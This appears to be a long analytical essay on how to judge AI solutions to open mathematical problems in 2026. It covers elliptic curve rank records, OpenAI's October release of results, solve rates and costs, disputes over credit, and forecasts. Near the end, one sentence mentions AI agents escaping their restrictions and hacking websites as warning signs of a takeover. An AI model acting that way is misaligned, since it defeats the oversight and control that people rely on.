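People are better than AI at building theories, or were in January. Litt describes how mathematicians "make friends" with a new kind of object by working out examples for months until they develop intuitions about it. Models could read the paper that introduced the object, but he thought they would need retraining to become familiar with it in this way. He wanted to see an interesting new definition, a good conjecture and the development of a theory as signs of progress.

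qtBench tests something close to this, because it often asks for a rule that explains known numbers. GPT-6 Astra's zero on that list points to a real weakness, but the ten genuine solutions from OpenAI's internal models suggest that it may not last.

### Known techniques and new ones

When Thomas Bloom helped choose problems for Epoch AI's collection, he looked for ones that were probably out of reach of current techniques. This assumes that some open problems can be solved by combining existing methods in the right way, while others need a method that nobody has invented yet. If AI solves only the first kind, its successes show that people left gaps in the literature, and a problem of the second kind could stay out of reach for a long time.

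The distinction is hard to apply. Litt calls it a continuum, since a new technique is arguably a hundred old things put together. Yuen, a specialist, says the individual tricks in the quantum proof may well be known, but the crucial choice appears after "a leap of intuition". He couldn't tell whether some existing theory would have made that choice obvious, and an hour of questioning ChatGPT didn't help.

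The other recent proofs seem to vary in how much they depend on new ideas. The cycle double cover proof needed few. The VP ≠ VNP proofs end with a very old trick, but they first need a compression step that Scott Aaronson found highly nontrivial. When the first Riemann proof appeared, nobody understood it well enough to say how much of it was new.

Litt proposes waiting five years after a proof and counting how many new results other people prove with its ideas. He cites a proof of a conjecture about finite fields. It introduced the "polynomial method", which became very influential. The unit distance proof has started well by this standard, because people adapted its technique to another of Erdős's conjectures within about a week. The test is sensible, but a five-year wait is awkward for comparing models that are replaced every few months.

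### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

In this case an old technique is known to work, and people and AI have used it on the same problem. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation

$$y^2=x^3+Ax+B,$$

with some restriction on $A$ and $B$ to exclude curves with sharp corners or crossings. Mathematicians look for points whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two such points generally meets the curve at a third, so known points lead to new ones. The rank is the number of independent points of infinite order in a smallest set that generates all the rest, apart from finitely many exceptional points. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many points of this kind.

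Mathematicians think most curves have rank 0 or 1. Whether the rank can be arbitrarily large is an open question. Quanta Magazine reports that most experts used to think it could, but that more recent evidence suggests otherwise.

Elkies's technique, which he used for his record in 2006, is to search a family of curves that all have a high rank to begin with:

1. Let $A$ and $B$ be polynomials in a variable $t$, so that each fraction $t$ gives a different curve.
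2. Choose them so that formulas in $t$ supply many independent points on nearly every curve at once. In Elkies's family there are 17, the most that is possible for a family of its type (a "K3 surface" over the fractions).
3. Go through many values of $t$, use a quick numerical test to pick out promising curves, and search those for extra points.

Elkies found 11 extra points at $t=-9529/5471$, which gave a rank of at least 28. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that he and Zev Klagsbrun searched the same family again and found a curve with 12 extra points, so its rank is at least 29.

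| Rank at least | Made public | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | May 2006 | Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 30 | August 20, 2026 | Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| 31 | August 23, 2026 | Alpöge and Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | By October 17, 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

The record for elliptic curve rank took 18 years to go from 28 to 29, and the next two increases became public within three days of each other. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell, who both know the field well, used an internal version of Claude with a fairly simple prompt.

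Epoch AI's problem collection included finding a curve of rank at least 30, and its *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* expresses the hope that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea." It is unclear whether Claude's solution did. Elkies checked that Claude's two curves don't belong to his family, so Claude did more than repeat his search. But Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method when Elkies wrote on August 25. In November, Quanta Magazine's "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" attributed the whole rise in rank from 29 to 32 to AI-assisted searches using the technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. Claude most likely applied an old technique to a new family.

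Even the human record before August is uncertain. In *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions*, Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026) list a rank-30 curve that they credit to Elkies and Klagsbrun and date to 2025. Elkies calls Claude's curve the first *published* one of rank 30, which is consistent with an earlier unpublished one. If the date is right, people had already reached rank 30, and Claude's first record beat only the publicly known record.

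Claude's second record lasted eight weeks. On October 17, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li had retaken the record with a curve whose two coefficients have 71 and 106 digits. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page in Andrej Dujella's tables of rank records, lists 32 independent points on the curve, so anyone with the right software can check the claim. In late November the record was still 32.

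The general theory advanced much less than the record. Besides his record curve, Elkies announced in 2006 that infinitely many elliptic curves have rank at least 19. As far as he knew in August 2026, nobody had improved on that 19. Finding more record curves can't settle whether ranks have a limit. That requires a theorem, and AI had got no further than people on this question.

### Failures on problems that look easier

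Claude Fable 5 found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, yet it failed on more than half of the obscure OEIS Open conjectures it tried. Many of these had probably received little attention. The comparison is suggestive at best, because some of these conjectures may still be extremely hard and the model had to write its proofs in Lean.

First Proof is a better test because people had already solved its problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on the second batch in June. OpenAI had disproved the unit distance conjecture about three weeks earlier, although it used an internal model to do so.

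In the October batch, GPT-6 Astra missed three problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. A pre-release version of the same model had disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture on sets with distinct subset sums, which Erdős couldn't settle and which is harder by human standards. But Astra's runs on First Proof cost only about $4 per problem, while one successful attempt on the conjecture cost $405. ProofCouncil, at about $190 per problem, missed only one. Unequal budgets may therefore explain much of the apparent jaggedness.

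Epoch AI's ratings contain a smaller mismatch. Epoch AI marked $M_{23}$, rated a "major advance", as solved nine days before the rank-30 problem was solved, although the rank-30 problem was in the lowest tier, "moderately interesting". The tiers rate notability, so this is only indirect evidence about difficulty.

### Whether human attention predicts AI success

If problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI, AI should do worse on problems that many people have tried. Two of the lists described earlier allow a rough comparison. Bloom's 68 Erdős problems are mostly well known and much studied, while the OEIS conjectures are obscure by design.

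Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of the 100 OEIS conjectures it tried but none of Bloom's 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results were almost identical. If the two lists were equally hard for Claude Fable 5, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. This is evidence that problems that are hard for people tend to be hard for these models too, but it doesn't show that the amount of attention a problem has received is a good predictor of whether AI can solve it. Bloom chose his problems partly because he thought they were difficult, and Gemini chose the OEIS conjectures partly because they suited automated proof, so the lists would probably differ in difficulty even if nobody had attempted any of the problems.

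The correlation also doesn't mean that a much-studied problem will stay unsolved for long. By the end of October, 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had been solved, mostly by models that were newer or had larger budgets.

A problem's age is a worse guide to how hard it is for people than the attention it has received, because a problem can stay open when few people have worked on it. Erdős problem 124 had been open for almost 30 years when Aristotle found its short proof. Citation counts are not much better. Litt looked up the 1996 paper that posed the harder version of that problem and found 14 citations, many of them probably to other questions in the paper. A great many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without bringing a proof closer. A more informative test would count the published partial results for every problem on one list before any model tries the problems, then compare the solve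 rates of problems with many partial results and problems with few.

Epoch AI has made a similar comparison for problems with known answers. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath rated each problem for background knowledge, execution (how long and fussy the work is), and creativity. Greg Burnham, one of Litt's interviewers, said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored lower on problems with higher ratings for background or execution, but that its scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings. GPT-5 and other models followed the same pattern. Burnham gave no sample size or correlation coefficients, and these models are from 2025.

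Burnham and Litt took this as support for Litt's view that such questions test knowledge more than reasoning. The creativity result fits that view, since the models did no worse on questions that people rated as creative. The background result fits less well with the idea that models have effectively memorized the literature, because they still scored lower on questions that required obscure knowledge. Litt suggested that Gemini might have less knowledge of advanced topics than other models, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5 showed the same pattern.

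## How much of a result is due to the model, the money spent and the people involved?

A solved problem may reflect a better model, a bigger budget, or people who chose the right question and had already done most of the mathematics. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is the best example for telling these causes apart, because it contains hundreds of results and some figures on how the company got them.

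### What OpenAI released

OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

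The 372 results come to 9.3% of the problems, but not all of them are full solutions. Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. The solve rate therefore depends on what one counts:

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
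| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by October 10 | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI has promised more Lean proofs, so the last figure should rise. But the Lean code doesn't always cover the result that a paper announces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but counting all 290 as computer-checked solutions would overstate the total by about 15%.

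OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A month later, Xena still listed three retractions, all due to a sign error in papers without Lean code. Three is very few for a release of this size, though experts will need months to read everything.

Only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples, and most are general proofs. The model's successes therefore go well beyond searching for objects that are easy to verify. This bears on one of Epoch AI's caveats, that AI might turn out to be especially good at problems whose answers a program can check.

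The 372 results are not all independent, and one good idea can add several to the count. One paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favorite trick of his in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he says "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time.

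### The number of attempts and the missing list

The main omission from OpenAI's previous big announcement was the number of attempts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. If OpenAI tried only those ten problems, each solution cost at most $2,000, but if it tried 1,000 at that price, the ten solutions cost an average of $200,000 each.

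*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports OpenAI's attempts at all ten problems that outside mathematicians had chosen for the February round of First Proof. In October OpenAI tried far more problems. It reported how many, but not how it had chosen them or which ones the model had failed to solve.

The mathematician Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the solved problems, complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not shared how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. He is right about the selection, but his complaint about failures is slightly overstated, because 372 results from 4,000 problems imply an overall failure rate of about 91%.

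But without a list of the failures, nobody can give the same 4,000 problems to another model, or work out whether this one did better in algebra than in geometry. The list would also show which problems are hard for machines, much as published partial results show where people got stuck. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, noticed that the release didn't settle the Whitehead conjecture, a well-known problem in topology. The model may have tried and failed, or OpenAI may never have given it the problem.

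Even without the list, we can compare the model's success rate on the top-ranked problems with its rate on the rest. Leech and colleagues say that the release covers 90 of the "top 500" open problems, as ranked by AI systems. OpenAI can't have tried more than 500 of these, so the model got a result on at least 18% of the ones it tried. If each result stands for one problem, the other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most about 8%.

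The model did at least twice as well on the top problems as on the rest. If important problems tend to be harder, we would expect the opposite. OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems, in which case the 9% figure mixes results from different budgets. It may also have left minor solutions unpublished, in which case the figure is too low.

### Why the earlier 45% is not comparable

Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is lower than the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, for which they cite a post on X by Elliot Glazer. The lower rate does not show that OpenAI's models had got worse.

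The likeliest explanation is a different mix of problems. Take the strong system from the invented example earlier, which solves 60% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. On a list where 70% of the problems are easy, it scores

$$0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.1=0.45,$$

and on a list with no easy problems it scores 10%. The same system could therefore produce something very close to both of OpenAI's figures.

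The two rates may also use different definitions of success. If the 45% counted only full solutions, the comparable October figure would be 5.9%. The budget per problem and the number of problems may have differed too. A rate of 45% could mean 9 out of 20, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, or 900 out of 2,000. The standard error for the October list is only about half a point, so luck explains very little of the 9%, but the choice of problems could explain a great deal.

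### What a result costs

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens, which would cost $100 to $1,000. At $1,000 each, all 372 results would cost about $372,000. A Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says the Navier–Stokes solution alone cost millions of dollars in computing power.

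These averages leave out the failures. OpenAI tried nearly 11 problems for every result it published. If each attempt used the same amount of computing time and money, a published result took about 32 hours of computing and between \$1,100 and \$11,000, and a full solution took about 51 hours. The real figures may be higher, because failed attempts can run longer than successful ones, as Astra's did on the Erdős problems.

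A count at one budget also doesn't show what the same model could do with more money. Suppose that 600 of the 4,000 problems each have a 50% chance of falling to a single attempt, another 2,400 have a 3% chance, and the remaining 1,000 are out of reach. If attempts are independent, the expected number solved after $k$ attempts at each problem is

$$600\,(1-0.5^k)+2400\,(1-0.97^k).$$

For $k=1$ this gives 372. But 372 is also what we would see if the model could always solve 372 of the problems and never any of the others. The difference appears only when someone spends more:

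| Attempts per problem | Solved, if many problems are within occasional reach | Solved, if the other problems are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 372 | 372 |
| 10 | 1,230 | 372 |
| 100 | 2,886 | 372 |

Epoch AI's tests suggest the truth is somewhere in between. On the 68 Erdős problems, Astra's first two solutions cost about \$10,000 each, including failed attempts, and the next three about \$67,000 each. On OEIS Open, spending ten times as much raised the solve rate by about ten percentage points. If similar gains applied to OpenAI's 4,000 problems, spending ten times as much on each would add about 180 to 400 results. This is only a rough estimate because the problem lists and models are different.

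First Proof's October batch shows the same pattern. Astra alone solved seven problems at a cost of about \$5 each. ProofCouncil, which runs on top of Astra, solved two more at over \$900 each. Money may not explain the whole improvement, because ProofCouncil's designers also decided how to organize the work. Reporting only that "Astra" solved nine problems would credit the model for results that also depended on the designers' work and a budget 52 times as large as the one Astra used alone.

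### A proof from outside the standard procedure

The best-known result in the release is an exception to the three-hour average. It concerns the zeta function's zeros in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region near the strip's edges, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the strip have real part below 1/8 either.

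It follows that the number of primes up to $x$ differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. For $x=10^{24}$, this bound is about $10^{21}$, compared with about $10^{12}$ under the Riemann hypothesis. The weaker result was major news in October, six weeks before the hypothesis itself was resolved. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University calls the weaker result "the most significant AI-for-math achievement so far, by quite a margin."

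OpenAI says that this proof didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing than OpenAI's average of about three hours, which seems likely. If that average includes this proof, the proof can't have taken more than about 1,100 hours, the total for all 372 results. If the average leaves it out, there is no such limit. The release therefore gives little indication of how much computing its most celebrated result needed.

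The proof also draws heavily on the work of people who took no part in producing it, including techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered. Dunn told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had expected to need new concepts. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They also quote Frank Calegari, who says that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. So the model's achievement was to find a connection that specialists had missed between methods some of them had developed.

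### Prompts, persistence and the choice of model

OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. A single prompt rules out the repeated help that Ernest Ryu gave ChatGPT, but it could still include a suggested method, a reference to a useful paper, or the expected answer. Outsiders can't check whether the prompts for the other 362 results included such hints.

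Some prompts contain no mathematical help. In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". Claude itself chose the related problem on which it made progress, and the request included no hint about how to approach it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude drew on decades of research by mathematicians. Two of the company's mathematicians then checked the paper and wrote a shorter account for experts, so people contributed mostly before and after the run.

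People can also supply persistence. Willison describes a project in which Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptography. The prompts included a reminder that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". This reminder adds no cryptographic knowledge, but it may keep a model from stopping at an easy result.

Wu's experience shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the model from that of the money spent. One of the October results is that Thompson's group $F$ is not amenable. (A group is amenable if one can assign each of its subsets a share of the whole that doesn't change when the subset is shifted.) Wu had tried this problem many times with ChatGPT, and guessed afterwards, "I didn't have the newest model or enough tokens."

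It might have taken both, and then there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that a problem's chance of being solved depends on the model and the budget as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 4% |
| New model | 9% | 30% |

Moving from the old model on a small budget to the new model on a large one adds 29 points. Changing the model first adds 8 points, and then raising the budget adds 21. Raising the budget first adds 3, and then changing the model adds 26. Both ways of dividing the credit are correct, so it is better to publish all four numbers than to argue over the shares.

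Outsiders can't produce such a table for the October release, because OpenAI hasn't released the model. OpenAI could produce one by running an older model on the same problems with the same prompts and budgets. It did something close to this with the unit distance conjecture.

### The Yang–Mills proof and the question of credit

The argument about credit has been sharpest over quantum Yang–Mills theory. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954. Physicists use its quantum version to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. For decades it gave them excellent predictions, but nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

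A common strategy for showing this goes roughly as follows:

1. Replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. On a finite grid, every quantity in the theory is an ordinary, well-defined integral.
2. Make the grid finer and finer, adjusting the strength of the force at each stage.
3. Prove that the theory's predictions settle down to definite limits.
4. Prove that these limits satisfy the basic requirements of quantum mechanics and relativity.

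In October 2026, OpenAI submitted a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics. Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, reports that the proof ran to 1,147 pages and that the committee refused to publish it before checking it. The proof covers the pure theory, which has force carriers but no quarks, and does not settle whether the theory has a mass gap.

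*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 25, 2026) gave the committee's view that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. A theory of particles that never interact also satisfies the usual requirements, so proving that some theory satisfies them would not be enough. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

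The model therefore supplied a valid construction, and people worked out what conditions it had to meet to count as a solution. Their work contributed to the result, though it came after the mathematics was finished. An automatic count would have either included the weaker theorem or excluded a proof that turned out to be good enough.

The committee was blunter about credit, writing that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited." It didn't name that work in its statement, but it may have meant a long series of papers from the 1980s by Tadeusz Bałaban, who made major progress on controlling the theory as the grid gets finer but didn't complete the construction. The committee was well placed to notice such an omission because one member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem.

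Missing citations are unfair to the earlier authors and make the model's contribution hard to measure. The model may have completed the last difficult step if earlier papers had carried out most of the construction, but it did much more if they supplied only general tools. A reader who can't see which parts are old will tend to credit the model with all of them. Epoch AI's label "human + AI" doesn't solve this, because it is for people who took part in finding the solution, and someone who wrote an earlier paper in the 1980s did not.

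Human proofs rest on earlier work too, but mathematicians usually say which ideas they used, so others can judge how much is new. Douglas and colleagues released the rest of OpenAI's material on November 25 and marked each item as unassessed. It is not yet clear how much the model added to those results.

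## Do solved problems predict later progress and abilities outside mathematics?

When AI solves a famous problem, people tend to predict that it will soon solve harder ones and that it will be good at research in other fields. The predictions about mathematics are easier to check because several people wrote down what they expected and by when.

### Forecasts made before AI solved famous problems

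In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

This was a bad miss, though not quite as bad as a gap of 28 years suggests. Take a forecaster who thinks the chance is the same every year and puts the median 30 years away. That forecaster gives a solution within two years a probability of

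$$1-2^{-2/30}\approx4.5\%,$$

which is low but not negligible. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, had put the chance at 7% by December 2027 and now calls that estimate "woefully off". But a single event is weak evidence about anyone's judgment. It favors a forecaster who had said 50% over Todd by only about seven to one.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". With enough forecasters, some will be right by luck, so picking out Schmidt afterwards has the same flaw as announcing only the problems a model solved.

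Forecasts of a score on a long test are more informative, because luck with individual problems mostly averages out. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, an Epoch AI test whose problems have known answers, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most other members of the forecasting panel predicted lower scores. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. Terence Tao was also too cautious when the test launched in November 2024, expecting that AI would not solve its hardest problems for at least several years.

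Epoch AI's corrections in June 2026 account for part of the rise. The panel made its forecast for the original version, which had errors in so many problems that even a perfect mathematician probably couldn't have scored 97%. The 32% forecast was still too low, because models had already beaten it on the original version.

Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. These forecasters expected more by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. Their one clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

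Vaguer predictions have also held up. In 2023, Tao predicted that AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder judges that he was right. In 2000, Timothy Gowers wrote that computers would completely revolutionize pure mathematical research "during the next century". Both predictions were right about the direction, but they were hard to get wrong because Tao's depends on what counts as "reliable" and Gowers's allows a hundred years.

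### Did they misjudge the problems or the pace?

Todd gives two reasons for the low FrontierMath forecast. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misread what percentages mean on a test like FrontierMath, where a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly.

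In forecasts of FrontierMath scores, the choice of starting point matters more than the formula. One formula converts scores to odds, the number of solved problems divided by the number of unsolved ones. The top score was 2% before OpenAI's model o3. The rise from 2% to 40.7% multiplied the odds by about 34, and the rise from 40.7% to 94% multiplied them by about 23. Someone who assumed at the end of 2025 that the odds would grow by another factor of 34 would have predicted 96% for the end of 2026, which looks excellent now. But o3 had scored 24% at about the time the forecasters started, and counting from 24% instead of 2%, the same method predicts only 60%.

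These are mostly mistakes about pace. FrontierMath has several hundred problems, so misjudging a few of them would barely have changed the forecast. Todd's 7% for a major open problem was also a mistake about difficulty, because Todd expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. The gap exists, since models still fail on most open problems, but they went from nearly perfect scores on the first kind to major successes on the second within a few months.

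### Romik's prediction

In a commentary for Epoch AI from about July 2026, Dan Romik expected at least one "genuinely dramatic" result from AI within a year. But Romik thought that, for at least that long, any breakthrough proofs would be "fairly short" and would "skew heavily" towards counterexamples and rare objects.

This was a fair description of the previous few months. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples, and the cycle double cover proof, though general, was short. August's results mostly fit too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* lists a construction of "non-sofic" groups, whose existence had been in doubt for years, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about algebras of operators. But the same batch included a general result, a better upper limit on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions,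 which replaced a limit that had stood since 1978.

The pattern broke down in October.

| Result | Month (2026) | Counterexample or rare object? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | October | No | 199 pages |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | October | No | 62 pages |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | October | Arguably, since the proof constructs the theory | 1,147 pages |
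| Riemann hypothesis | November | No | About 76,000 lines of Lean in the shorter version |
| VP ≠ VNP | November | No | 70 pages |

Leech and colleagues count only about one in five results in OpenAI's entire October release as a counterexample. Romik was therefore right to expect a dramatic result, but the expected limits on AI's breakthroughs lasted about three months instead of a year.

It's hard to say whether Romik misjudged how difficult long general proofs are for AI or how quickly models would improve. Such proofs may never have been especially hard for AI, and laboratories had not spent enough on them. Or they may have been hard for the models of July, and better models arrived sooner than Romik expected. Running a July model on the October problems with the October budget would distinguish between these explanations, but the published record contains no such test.

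Others made similar mistakes that summer. The Decoder wrote that the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people, and noted that AI had solved nothing in the two highest tiers of Epoch AI's collection. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought more computing power could change this, and he was soon proved right. On August 28, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians." That claim now looks wrong if it is about solving well-defined problems, but a list of solved problems can't refute it if it is about everything mathematicians do, such as inventing theories and choosing good questions.

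### Why a rate is easier to forecast than a date

If a problem has a 10% chance of being solved each year, there is a 90% chance that it will be solved between about six months and 28 years from now, so even someone who knows the yearly chance exactly can't give a useful date.

With 1,000 such problems, we would expect 100 solutions in the first year. If the problems are independent, the standard deviation is

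$$\sqrt{1000\times0.1\times0.9}\approx9.5,$$

so the total will very probably be between 80 and 120. Nobody needs to know which problems will fall.

The weak point is the assumption that problems are solved independently, since they all depend on the same few AI models. Suppose the next model is equally likely to solve 5% or 15% of a list of 1,000 problems. The expected number of solutions is still 100, but the actual number will almost certainly be close to 50 or 150. A longer list would average out differences between individual problems, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the next model. This is also why the FrontierMath forecasts could be so far off despite covering hundreds of problems.

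Thomas Bloom expected this kind of unevenness on Epoch AI's collection. He thought each new model would bring new classes of problem within reach, producing batches of solutions followed by long quiet periods. Daniel Litt similarly predicted a spate of solutions to the easier problems and then a lull. The predicted spate came when four of the collection's problems were solved between July 28 and August 20, but mathematics as a whole had no lull that autumn. Herbst describes one week in November that brought the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and an OpenAI paper on how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers, a question open since the late 1960s.

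Solutions may also come in clusters, because solving one problem can make it easier to solve another. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) contrasts Go, a contest between people, with mathematics, where theorems stay proved and results accumulate. OpenAI's solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for example, used two other new results from the same release.

### What the counts show

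In the same post, djbinder describes progress from models that people mocked a few years ago because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers, through the olympiad gold of 2025, to AI that is now "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". These milestones come from different tests, so they show the order of events but not a rate of progress that anyone could extrapolate.

Bloom's database of Erdős problems covers the whole period. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Willems's first snapshot had about 352 solved problems on a list of roughly 990, which is about the list's size in August 2025. By early August 2026, the list had 565 solved problems. If the snapshot dates from August 2025, the solved total grew by around 18 a month over the following year, more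 than three times as fast as before.

AI accounts for only part of that increase. Rediscovered proofs and newly added problems also contributed. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment function, which attracted many more people to the site. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom was surprised to see hobbyists and undergraduates with public models produce most of the new results in early 2026, ahead of the companies' more advanced internal models. The solve count therefore depends on how many people are trying as well as how good the models are.

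The database also misses the most dramatic part of the trend. By mid-October it barely reflected OpenAI's release that month, so anyone extrapolating from its count would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

Another difficulty is that open problems run out. In September, Willison (2026) quoted Tao's warning that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". Between late August and late October, 17 (25%) of Bloom's 68 selected problems were solved. If each remaining problem kept a 25% chance of being solved in every two-month period, the next three periods would bring about 13, 10 and 7 solutions. The number of solutions per period would fall by more than half even though AI had become no weaker. Forecasters should therefore extrapolate the chance of solving each remaining problem rather than the number of solutions.

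Even that chance may change, because the remaining problems are probably harder and new models keep coming out. Tao adds that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions, because a mere rumor that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. That would leave fewer new problems for everyone, including people who want to use them to test AI.

### From mathematics to research judgment

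When Epoch AI launched its collection of open problems in January 2026, it suggested that the problems could help track "research taste", the ability to choose a promising direction and notice the right patterns. Theoretical mathematics depends heavily on this ability because there are far too many possible approaches to try them all. Epoch AI argued that if AI solves problems that have resisted serious human effort, it might be "moving toward superhuman research taste in general."

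The first attempts illustrate poor taste. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions of the problems, which had known solutions. On the real problems, they sometimes persisted with numerical optimization when the problem probably needed a conceptual idea, and sometimes identified the problem as open and stopped trying. Models that solve such problems have presumably become better at choosing an approach, or at least more likely to keep trying different ones.

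As an alternative explanation, Epoch AI suggested that mathematics, like chess and Go, may be unusually easy for machines because it is formal. Because the rules of chess determine who won, a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Lean can play a similar role in mathematics by checking a model's proofs without a human expert. Biology and economics have no comparable check, and an experiment may take months and still give an ambiguous result.

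An AI's success in mathematics is stronger evidence of other abilities than success in chess was. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was a general-purpose system, so whatever it learned about reasoning could in principle carry over to other subjects. The system's generality doesn't show how much carries over, though.

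Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, makes a different argument for treating solved problems as a sign of general ability. He recalls that twenty years ago, people who thought an AI takeover was far-fetched said there would be warning signs first, such as AI solving Millennium problems. Now that such signs have appeared, he objects to people who deny that they ever mattered and ask for a new one.

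Aaronson is right that people shouldn't discard a test just because AI has passed it. But people chose solving a Millennium problem as a sign when they assumed that only a very general intelligence could do it, and many once assumed the same about chess. If the assumption turned out to be wrong, that would be a legitimate reason to drop the sign, but the evidence would have to come from outside mathematics. Aaronson's case doesn't rest on mathematics alone, since his signs also included AI agents escaping their restrictions and hacking websites.

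### Other abilities in the same period

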